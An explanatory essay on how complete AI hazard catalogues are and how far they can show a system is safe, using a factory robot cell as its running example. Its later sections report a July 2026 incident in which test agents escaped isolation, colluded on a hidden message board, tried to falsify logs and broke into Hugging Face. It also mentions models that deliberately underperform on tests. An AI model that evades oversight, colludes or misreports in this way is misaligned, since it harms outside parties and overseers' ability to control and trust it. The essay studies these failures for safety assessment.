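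Deriving a taxonomy from incidents avoids authors copying each other's lists. But a taxonomy derived from 499 incidents will fit those 499, so it needs a test on incidents its makers haven't used. They could, for example, draw up the headings from 300 incidents and then sort the other 199. If four of these fitted nowhere, about 2% of similar incidents would fall outside the taxonomy. Even if all 199 fitted, the makers could be 95% confident only that less than about 1.5% of similar incidents would fall outside it.

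This percentage is based on publicly reported incidents, and a chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to get into the newspapers than a robot arm that stops a few centimetres from a packer. It is also a share of incidents, not of hazards. If one type of accident happens every week and fifty others each happen once in a decade, a catalogue that contained only the common type would cover more than 90% of incidents but miss 50 of the 51 hazards. A hazard that hasn't yet led to an incident doesn't appear in the figures.

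The result also depends on how broad the headings are, since almost any incident would fit a catalogue whose only heading was "malfunction". A useful test would check whether a heading would have prompted a specific question about the incident. For the kneeling packer, "robustness" alone probably wouldn't, while "people in unusual postures" would. At least two people should also sort the incidents independently and compare their results. Slattery and colleagues had one person sort each risk, and say they haven't formally tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks with their taxonomy.

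### Two teams and one estimate

Unlike these tests, capture-recapture can be used for the hazards of one particular system. Biologists use it to count the fish in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch more. If 60% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish.

Suppose two teams analyse the robot cell separately. Team A finds 30 hazards and team B finds 24, of which 18 are on both lists. B has found 18 of A's 30 hazards, or 60%. If B finds 60% of hazards in general, then its 24 hazards are 60% of the total, so the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general:

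**Estimated total = (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards on both lists**

The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 34 to 45 hazards in total, so the teams may have missed anywhere from none to nine.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is about equally easy to find. The table shows what happens when either assumption is wrong.

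| | A finds | B finds | Both find | Found in total | Estimated total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 | 40 |
| Both teams use a catalogue that leads them away from ten further hazards | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 | 50 |
| Half of the hazards are obvious and half are obscure | 22 | 22 | 17 | 27 | 28 | 40 |

In the second row, neither team finds any of the ten further hazards, so the formula's inputs don't change. The teams would report finding 90% of the hazards when they had found 72%. Capture-recapture therefore can't reveal a gap in a catalogue that both teams use.

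In the third row, the teams don't share a catalogue. Each team finds 90% of the 20 obvious hazards and 20% of the 20 obscure ones. Their lists overlap heavily because both teams find most of the obvious hazards, and the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that few hazards remain to be found. The teams would estimate that they had missed one hazard when they had missed 13. Such differences between hazards are probably normal, since a moving arm is easier to notice than a replacement camera with a different voltage.

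The factory can reduce these errors by giving the teams different methods. For example, one team could start from the catalogue, while the other, which would include a packer and a maintenance technician, could start from possible injuries. If the methods lead the teams to different hazards, their lists will overlap less and the estimate may be too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

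Somebody also has to decide which entries count as the same hazard. Team A may have written "the detector misses a worker" where Team B has "the detector misses a worker in steam" and "the detector misses a worker wearing a hood". If the person comparing the lists matches entries loosely and finds a match for all 24 of B's, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 24 = 30, and the analysis looks complete. Analysts often differ in this way. According to Siddique, five experienced engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes), partly because they break the system down in different ways and at different levels of detail.

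The estimate is therefore better evidence that a catalogue is incomplete than that it is complete. If two teams have only three hazards in common, many are probably missing. If they share nearly all of them, they may have found everything, or they may have missed the same hazards because they think alike.

### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear risk assessment

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, and they distinguish several kinds of uncertainty when they estimate the probability that a reactor core will melt. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers, such as how often a pump fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as an operator's behaviour under stress. **Completeness uncertainty** concerns whatever the analysis leaves out.

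Some omissions are deliberate. For example, an analyst may leave out fires or earthquakes because another team is studying them. Since she knows what she left out, she can make a rough upper estimate of its effect or warn readers not to use her result for decisions that depend on it. The exclusions in the Fraunhofer catalogue are also deliberate.

Other omissions are accidental, and nobody can quantify them. In 1978 an expert group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the first large study of reactor risk in the United States. The group concluded that such a study can't be mathematically complete, and that the aim should be to show with reasonable assurance that whatever is missing contributes little to the risk.

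An analyst should therefore try to find out how much risk the missing hazards carry, because their number is a poor guide to their importance. Suppose the factory has listed 36 hazards that together lead to one injury in a hundred years, and has overlooked only the faster arm, which leads to one every five years. The list contains 36 of the 37 hazards, or 97%, but only about 5% of the risk.

To guard against accidental omissions, nuclear regulators rely on several independent layers of protection, generous safety margins and continued monitoring. A fence around the robot cell similarly protects a worker even if the detector misses her for a reason nobody has thought of.

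Steimers and Schneider accept that their list can't be assumed to stay complete, since new accidents may reveal new weaknesses and new AI methods may bring others. Their risk management process therefore includes continued observation, in which manufacturers follow the press, the specialist literature and accident data after a product goes on sale, and withdraw it in time if necessary.

### Checklists and unaided judgement

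An incomplete checklist may still be useful to an analyst. According to IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, the main strength of checklists is that they give people without specialist knowledge the benefit of other people's experience. The standard also states that checklists contain only what somebody already knows or has imagined, work poorly in new situations with no relevant history, and can encourage people to tick boxes instead of exploring ideas.

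All of this applies to AI catalogues. The hardware entry shows their strength. It was added only after people died, and an analyst who uses the list now doesn't have to relearn that lesson. Without the entry, a machine-learning specialist could easily forget about the processor. The warning about new situations matters more for AI than for most technologies, because developers often use AI for tasks that no machine has done before.

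People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. Some got a version missing several main branches, such as faults in the ignition. They should have moved all the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics weren't much better. Similarly, an assessor whose catalogue has no heading for the way the arm moves may not notice that anything is missing.

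These weaknesses mostly come from reading the catalogue first. If an analyst instead begins by walking round the cell, talking to the packers and writing down everything that worries her, the catalogue can't narrow her search, and reading it afterwards can only add hazards. This takes longer, and it works only if she doesn't already know the catalogue by heart, as a professional assessor soon will. In that case, the factory could ask someone else to do the first round.

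Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and say an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses each relevant one. These records would show that the organisation had considered every heading, but not that it had found the hazards. A team that quickly marks most headings "not applicable" can produce the same kind of record as one that examines each carefully.

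### Does an AI assistant widen the search?

Engineers increasingly ask language models to draft hazard analyses. A model has been trained on far more accident reports and standards than any one analyst has read, so it could suggest hazards she would never think of. But she may treat its answer as a checklist and overlook hazards that aren't on it.

Siddique calls this effect the "competence shadow". He describes four ways in which it can arise when an engineer starts by reading a model's analysis:

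- **Framing.** The model's categories influence what she regards as a hazard. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, a model might concentrate on collisions and mechanical failures and miss the ways in which someone with dementia might misunderstand the robot.
- **Attention.** Checking the model's entries is a limited task with visible progress, while searching for missing ones has no clear end. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort on checking.
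- **Confidence.** If she finds a hazard that the model didn't mention, she may doubt herself and drop it.
- **Time.** Managers who see a model produce a draft in minutes may give her less time.

Siddique's model multiplies the effects together, because each one reduces what the previous ones have left. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot cell has 40 hazards, of which the engineer would find 30 on her own and the language model finds 24. If the two work separately and their omissions are unrelated, she should find about 12 of the 16 hazards that the model misses, for a total of 36. Now suppose that she reads the model's list first, and that framing, attention, confidence and time pressure leave her with 80%, 70%, 80% and 80% of her ability to add to it, or about 36% combined. She then adds about four hazards instead of 12, for a total of 28, which is fewer than the 30 she would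 have found alone.

The assistant may do less damage than this. With these figures, reading the model's list first helps as long as she adds more than six hazards, half the number she could add working separately. The dispute is therefore about how strong the four effects are in practice. Siddique's paper is theoretical and doesn't measure them, and the 60 to 70 percent is his own estimate.

The experiments Siddique cites support both sides. In one, 64% of a language model's answers to hazard analysis questions contained useful information. In another, which tested four models on a standard method for chemical plants, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. A third found that about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT-4 listed needed correction by an expert, though today's much stronger models would probably do better. But these results mostly concern whether the models'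 entries are right, and what matters here is which hazards are missing after an engineer has worked with the model. The closest evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Consultants' tasks differ from hazard analysis, but an engineer may also not know which hazards are beyond the model's abilities.

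Siddique compares starting from the model's draft with three alternatives. The engineer and the model can analyse the system independently, and a lead analyst can then combine the results. The engineer can do her own analysis first and then ask the model what is missing. Or she can use the model only for formatting, cross-references and similar tasks. He argues that working independently removes all the effects except time pressure. Asking the model afterwards leaves her free to search in her own way, though she may still defer to the model when they disagree.

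A capture-recapture estimate requires the engineer and the model to list hazards independently. If the engineer instead reads the model's 24 hazards, accepts them all and adds four, her list has 28 entries, 24 of which are also on the model's list. The formula then gives 24 × 28 / 24 = 28, which implies that nothing is missing, although 12 of the 40 hazards are. Even if she and the model work separately, the estimate may be too low, because the model has probably learned from the same standards and catalogues that she uses.

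## Do the catalogues cover the severe risks of general-purpose models and AI agents?

The robot cell's detector does one thing, so two teams can try to list everything that could go wrong with it. But companies now also build products on general-purpose models, which can draft letters, write software and plan repairs. Some of these models work as **agents**, which carry out a task over many steps and use tools, for example to run programs or change settings. The older catalogues were mostly developed around systems with a stated purpose, and some of their headings are hard to apply when a system has no fixed purpose.

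### No fixed task and no faulty part

A tester can count a detector's misses because everyone agrees what a miss is. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2019) distinguishes systems that solve a fixed set of tasks from general systems, which have no such set. Customers will soon use a general system for tasks its developer never tested, so any single figure for its correctness depends on which tasks the developer picked. Robustness is no easier to measure, because nobody has stated the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

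Harm can also come from a model that works well. Under security, the catalogues cover protecting a system from attackers, but an attacker may be one of the model's customers. In that case, better quality means more risk. Suppose a criminal project has ten steps, the criminal needs the model for each of them, and one wrong answer ruins the project. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes all ten in 0.6% of attempts. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes them in 35%, nearly 60 times as often. The same accuracy would make the second model the better choice for a factory that wanted help planning repairs.

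Agents' actions can be safe individually but together cause an accident. Suppose the factory uses one agent to adjust the arm's speed to clear backlogs, while the supplier uses another to install updates to the detector. So far, detecting a worker and stopping the arm has taken at most 1.0 second, and a worker needs at least 1.25 seconds to reach the arm. The factory's agent then speeds up the arm, which adds 0.15 seconds to the stopping time, and the supplier's agent installs a more accurate detector that takes 0.15 seconds longer. Either change alone would raise the total to 1.15 seconds, but together they raise it to 1.3 seconds, and the arm hits a worker although each agent did its job.

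### The sources of risk in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, organises risk differently. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks, which are specific to the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread through the products that companies build on a model. The chapter's drafters say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind. According to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

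The chapter lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk in three groups: **capabilities** (what a model can do), **propensities** (what it tends to do), and **affordances and other sources** (what its configuration and surroundings make possible). The table shows all 37 in shortened form, each beside the closest property in the older catalogues.

| Closest older property | Capabilities | Propensities | Affordances and other sources |
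|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, reliability | | Making things up or obscuring sources; unreliable performance; misalignment with human intent | |
| Fairness, ethical risk mitigation | Seriously infringing fundamental rights | Discriminatory bias; misalignment with human values; lawlessness | |
| Controllability, human agency | Operating autonomously; evading oversight; manipulating or deceiving people | Resisting changes to its goals, or seeking power | Level of human oversight |
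| Transparency, explainability | | | Lack of either; use for unsuitable purposes |
| Security | | | Removal of guardrails; theft of the model; weak infrastructure security |
| Safety | Controlling physical systems | | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| A property that the older lists count as desirable | Learning new tasks (functional adaptability); using tools (interoperability) | | Scalability |
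| **None** | Cyber attack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; long-term planning; reasoning about itself; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling text, images and other media | Using its capabilities in harmful ways; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them | How the developer releases the model; number of users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the surroundings; interaction with other AI systems |

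Fifteen of the 37 have no counterpart, though a more generous reading of the older headings would leave fewer. These fifteen include half of the capabilities. Some of those, such as long-term planning, are things customers pay for, and a quality catalogue has no reason to treat them as weaknesses. The fifteen also include facts about the world, such as the number of users, that no test of the model would reveal.

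Some of the matches are loose. The controllability calculation for the supervisor and his stop button assumed that the arm wasn't trying to get past him. That assumption is unsafe for a model that resists changes to its goals or recognises when people are testing it.

Developers also use the list differently from a quality catalogue. A provider who follows the Code starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under each, the provider lists risks that could come from the model, then uses the sources to work out which of them are systemic. Four risks are always on the list:

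- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyber attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider then writes scenarios in which it might occur. This is closer to the hazard analysis in Guide 51 than to a quality assessment, because the sources help people think of scenarios and nobody has to score the model on each source. The Code also calls the list non-exhaustive, so covering all 37 entries wouldn't be enough.

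The chapter's narrow scope limits its usefulness to other analysts. It does not apply to the supplier of a factory's person detector or to a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model, though either could still use the list.

### Capability thresholds

Large developers also publish **frontier safety frameworks**, which name dangerous capabilities and state what the developer will do when a model acquires one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High or Critical capability level triggers a response. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs stronger protection against theft and, if outsiders will use it, safeguards against misuse. In that version, OpenAI hadn't yet specified how it would respond to a Critical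 level.

A quality requirement sets the level a system must reach before a factory buys it, while a threshold sets the level at which a model becomes too capable for its safeguards. Both need measurements. If a test underestimates the detector, the factory rejects a good product, but if a test underestimates a model's hacking skills, the developer may release the model without enough protection. The Code therefore tells providers to put real effort into drawing out a model's abilities, and to guard against models that deliberately do badly in tests.

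The gap in OpenAI's framework soon mattered. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. Less than two weeks later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level.

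OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the newest account, describes three stages (research, internal use and release), with a safety review before a model can move to the next. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach. OpenAI now also writes safety cases, and has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it meets the company's standards. Its protections thus begin well before release and no longer depend only on whether a model has crossed a set threshold.

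Threshold lists have gaps as well. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every provider must consider. The lists serve different institutions, so neither is obviously wrong, but an analyst who took OpenAI's three tracked areas as a complete list of severe risks would miss harmful manipulation.

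Thresholds also indicate little about what a model tends to do with its abilities. Developers cover that in other documents, some of which resemble property catalogues. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow these values.

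### Two proposals that connect the approaches

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to show developers which design choices affect safety. In the first half of their survey, they list characteristics that earlier research had linked to safety problems:

| Heading | What to ask about the system |
|---|---|
| Internal | Can people interpret its goals and behaviour? Does it run for long periods without a reset? Does it have a model of itself? Is it disposed to modify itself? |
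| Effect of the environment on the system | Does it adapt to feedback? Can it reach its own code or reward system? Can it change its input and output channels? Can an operator intervene? |
| Effect of the system on the environment | Can it act physically? Do people rely on it to prevent harm? |

These are characteristics of a system, as in a quality catalogue, and a developer can often choose them during design. But each is on the list because of a particular danger. The robot cell's detector, for example, falls under the last question. It has no motor and can't hurt anyone directly, but the factory relies on it to stop the arm. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that such a system needs an effective fail-safe and spare capacity in case it fails.

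The second half of the survey is a wider search under eight headings: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Under modification, for example, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the easily overlooked point that even a system without memory can be affected by its past, because its environment has a memory.

They don't claim the list is exhaustive, and they leave out malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly. They also acknowledge that they haven't fully considered performance, autonomy and generality, the qualities that distinguish today's most advanced models. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020) later addressed part of this gap by separating capability, generality and control. A chess program, for example, is very capable but not general, so a single scale from weak to powerful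 AI would misplace it.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts the methods of the nuclear industry, where analysts trace chains of events that lead to an accident and estimate how likely each chain is. AI has no fixed set of components like pumps and valves, so the paper starts instead with a taxonomy of a system's aspects, mainly its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains and its affordances. Assessors use the taxonomy as an index, which they can fill with hazards adapted from fields with more experience. For example, they can take "phishing" from an established catalogue of attackers' techniques and ask what an AI system with a good knowledge of psychology could do with it.

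Wisakanto and colleagues then use three kinds of analysis, which are easiest to follow with the factory's speed-setting agent:

- **Bottleneck analysis** looks at what currently holds a danger back. If only a technician can raise the arm's speed above a safe limit, her approval is the bottleneck, and giving the agent her password removes it.
- **Competence-incompetence analysis** considers harm from doing something well as well as from doing it badly. The agent may misread the backlog, or it may clear it efficiently by running the arm too fast.
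- **Aspect interaction analysis** considers combinations. Knowing how the arm works is harmless without access to its settings, and access does little damage without the knowledge.

The competence question fills one of the largest gaps in the quality catalogues because it leads an assessor to treat good performance as a possible hazard. She then has the more difficult task of estimating the probability of events that have never happened. A taxonomy can help her identify these events, but it doesn't provide their probabilities.

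### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both forms of isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

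Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential details, so the details of their account are less certain than its main findings.

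They think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and neither describes anyone who intended an attack, so an assessor who looked only for malicious users would have found none.

The table matches the reports to the older headings, most of which give little guidance on running a hacking test on the model itself.

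| Heading | Question it suggests | What happened | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Can an agent get out of its isolated environment? | Agents reached the internet and then Hugging Face | Yes |
| Controllability, intervenability | Will somebody notice and stop the agents in time? | OpenAI began containment a week after the attack ended | Yes |
| Transparency | Do warnings reach people who can act on them? | One team saw agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled an alarm in July didn't grasp their significance | Only if the assessor counts colleagues as stakeholders |
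| Auditability | Can the agents falsify the records? | Agents tried to | Perhaps |
| Functional correctness | Can anyone solve the tasks? | No model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board | Probably not, since the heading is about answers |
| None | What can many agents do together? | Hundreds divided up the work and shared what they found | No |
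| None | Who outside the company could suffer, and how would they find out? | Hugging Face discovered the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible | No |

The two reports differ on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The question still matters to any auditor who plans to rely on an agent's log, because an agent might deliberately hide a near miss, whereas the robot cell's detector could only fail to record one.

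#### Security and controllability

Considering security did lead OpenAI to the right question, since it had built the isolation for that purpose, but its answer was wrong. OpenAI concludes in its report that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that may not be apparent "when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Checking a catalogue one property at a time can miss combinations in the same way, and here the combined weaknesses all fell under one heading, security.

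An assessor considering controllability would have timed the response. The alarm that finally worked came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had regained internet access, and OpenAI linked their activity to Hugging Face the next day. The attack had taken three days. As with the supervisor beside the arm, most of the delay came before anyone recognised the danger, although there had been earlier chances to do so. On 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about the agents, but the staff on call advised that the test needn't stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs.

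The heading would have missed that a technical system can also act as the controller. In the July incident, agents took instructions from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent recognised that it shouldn't act against an outside company's systems and paused, until another agent gave the order to go ahead with a six-minute deadline. An assessor also has to ask whose instructions a system will accept.

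#### Many agents and third parties

No heading in the older catalogues would easily have led an assessor to consider how many agents run at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a single agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out of its environment. A test of a few hundred separate agents may well show no escapes. But if 1,200 agents run at once, there is a 70% chance that at least one escapes. If they can't communicate, about one escapes on average. If they can, the first to escape tells the others how, and the average rises to about 840, even though each agent's own chance of finding a way out is still one in a thousand.

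OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the message board when they could work on a task for longer. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The models' capabilities were the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone wouldn't capture the difference.

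Most of the catalogues leave out outsiders for a simpler reason. They refer to users, operators and stakeholders, who usually have some connection to a system, while Hugging Face had none. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI came forward. The agents also misused an account at another organisation and a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

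The newer lists cover these risks better. The Code includes collusion between AI systems, and its entry on lawlessness includes disregard for the legally protected interests of the people affected. The 2019 question of whether a system can change its input and output channels fits the message board quite well. The remark that the environment has a memory fits too, because the agents left notes that later agents could use.

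### Can a broad reading rescue the old headings?

A defender of the older catalogues can reply that, read properly, they cover all this. ISO/IEC 25059 inherits compatibility from the general software model. One part of compatibility, co-existence, means that a product can share an environment with other products without harming them, which seems to cover agents and third parties. In arc42's summary, a safe product does no harm to businesses or software, which would include Hugging Face. The defender could add that a separate heading for coordination might mislead, since OpenAI trains its agents to work together and doesn't consider communication between them a problem in itself.

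The wording supports this reply, but the reply is easier to make after the incident than before. An engineer checking for co-existence would normally look at whether one program uses up memory that another needs. Something like that happened in early July, when heavy traffic from the agents brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI's staff investigated, found that the agents had gained administrator rights, closed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. An assessor checking for co-existence could have recorded the outage correctly and still not asked what the agents were saying to each other.

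The safety heading applies to a stated setting, which here was a sealed environment with no outsiders. The assessor would have had to imagine that the seal might fail before she could include Hugging Face, so the heading would only have helped her record the important idea after she had thought of it.

Broad terms such as "safety", "security" and "malfunction" can cover any incident, so they don't direct analysts to a particular risk. A specific question, such as "Could these agents exchange information, and what would they do with it?", covers far less but requires someone to investigate. Like any checklist, though, such questions mostly come from past experience. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out after an incident whether different copies of a model colluded and whether an agent would have been willing to do worse, among other things. These questions would be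 good additions to the next catalogue, though future incidents may raise others.

Even a narrow question helps only if the people running the test see it. The Code's entry on collusion dates from July 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices align with the Code, about two weeks after one of its agents left the first note asking others for a missing file. The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The Code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later situations. Lighter tests should take place throughout development, but a provider could follow the Code without ever working through the list of sources for such a prototype.

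## Does satisfying a catalogue show that a system is safe?

Suppose an assessor works through every heading of ISO/IEC 25059, adds the questions about agents and outsiders that the older lists lack, and finds the robot cell adequate on each. The supplier would now like to advertise the cell as safe. To get there, it needs an argument like this:

1. Every hazard of the cell comes from a weakness in some property on the list.
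2. Every property on the list is adequate in the cell's intended use.
3. Therefore the cell is acceptably safe.

A buyer who sees a certificate with every property ticked will probably conclude that the system is safe, although ISO/IEC don't make this argument and few engineers would defend it in this form.

### Harm from a system that works

The claim that every hazard comes from a weakness is the easiest to dispute, because a system can hurt people while doing what its designers wanted. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, thinks that much work on AI safety overlooks this. Developers often treat a system as safe if it follows their intentions, but safety engineers treat those intentions only as requirements, and meeting them can itself cause harm.

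One of her examples is an automated car that must get into the right lane before a turn. It can meet this requirement by cutting in front of a lorry. The car needs a separate safety requirement that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. Measuring how reliably the car finds its lane would not reveal the need for this second requirement. The robot cell has the same kind of hazard, because the faster arm reaches a worker even though the detector detected her in time.

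OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, make a similar point about much more powerful systems in a proposal from around 1 December 2026. They argue that even a fully aligned system, one that acts as people intend, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

The supplier could reply by adding "safety" to the list, or "a specification that does no harm". Every hazard would then come from a weakness in a listed property, but only by definition, and the assessor still couldn't rate the added property without a hazard analysis. If she uses only properties she can measure without one, the claim that every hazard comes from a listed property is no longer true by definition, but tests of completeness can't establish it for a particular system.

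### Adequate for which use?

As with robustness "under any circumstances", a measured property is little evidence of safety unless the operating conditions are specified. According to Khlaaf, most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering its operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow.

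The detector misses one in ten welders. In the hall where welders make up 5% of the people who enter, it misses about 0.6% of everyone, and in a hall where they make up 30%, it misses about 3.1%. If the requirement is to miss no more than 1%, the detector passes in the first hall and fails in the second, so a certificate that records only "robustness: adequate" is wrong for one of the two buyers.

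Certificates for parts don't carry over to the finished product either. Many suppliers start from a ready-made model and train it further for their own task. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that this fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so earlier validation no longer applies.

For some uses, no current model may be adequate by itself. Functional safety standards assign each safety function an integrity level according to the risk. At the strictest level, SIL 4, a function may fail at most about once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) that learned models for common classification tasks get between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Models have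 improved since then, but a person detector that misses one person in a thousand would still fail ten times too often. A factory that needed SIL 4 would also need other protection, and the detector's own properties couldn't show whether the combination was good enough.

### From adequate parts to a safe whole

Even if the list covered every hazard and every property were adequate, the system might still be unsafe, because an adequate property can leave some risk. Suppose the factory accepts each of the cell's 40 hazards as long as it causes no more than one injury in a hundred years. If each is right at that limit, the cell injures someone every two and a half years on average. Someone who checks one property or one hazard at a time will miss this. Measures can also create risk by interfering with one another, as the filter did when it delayed the stop.

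Combining good parts can also give less protection than it seems to. Two cameras that each miss one person in a thousand should together miss only one in a million if their errors are independent. Engineers can often assume independence for random hardware failures, but as Khlaaf explains, software failures are systematic. If both cameras run the same detector, both will overlook the kneeling packer. If nine in ten misses have a cause that both cameras share, the pair misses about one person in 1,100, which is barely better than one camera alone.

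Khlaaf rejects methods borrowed from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists how each component can fail and what happens as a result. These methods identify faults in components and can miss harm that arises from how the components work together.

### Starting from the conditions of use

Khlaaf's own proposal builds on MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. The analyst gives each hazard a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). A fatal accident that happens occasionally is rated 1C. The analyst then chooses measures to reduce the risk, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains.

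To help her find the hazards, Khlaaf extends the operational design domain from cars to AI in general. It has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm arises (the "vector"), protected characteristics such as age, and assets. The analyst fills in a field for each. This is how an entry for the robot cell might look:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
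| Source | System design, model training |
| Hazard | The training images contain no welding gear |
| Trigger | A welder in a hood and padded suit walks through the cell |
| Application | Manufacturing |
| People | A person whom the model is supposed to detect |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | None |
| Assets | Staff |
| Effect | The arm hits the welder |
| Risk before and after adding a scanner | 1C, then 1E |

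The fields help an assessor identify people a quality catalogue would miss. One of Khlaaf's examples is a worker who suffers lasting distress from labelling hateful texts used to train a model. An assessor who checked only the properties of the finished model would not learn of her. The category for people also distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting errors, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A factory that had to choose one of these for its supervisor might realise that he is mainly there to take responsibility for failures.

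Properties have a modest place here. They appear as sources of hazards, or as requirements that follow from the chosen measures.

Khlaaf wants assessors to go through all the categories and consider how they interact. The people, protected characteristics and assets alone give more than 2,000 combinations for a single application, so in practice the assessor has to choose among them. The categories are also another list that may be incomplete, though Khlaaf encourages users to extend it. Nobody can yet measure the failure probabilities of AI systems as engineers do for pumps and valves, and Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the frequencies, so the letter in "1C", which gives the frequency, may be little more than a guess.

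Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for land, sea and air. Khlaaf's advice is sensible for a company that builds a product on a model, but the model's developer can't follow it completely because it doesn't know all the uses.

### STPA

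Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, starts from losses in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Khlaaf names it among the techniques that safety engineers need for harm that arises from interactions. The analyst:

1. names the losses that nobody will accept, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could lead to them;
2. draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back;
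3. asks of each command when it would be unsafe;
4. works out what could cause each unsafe command.

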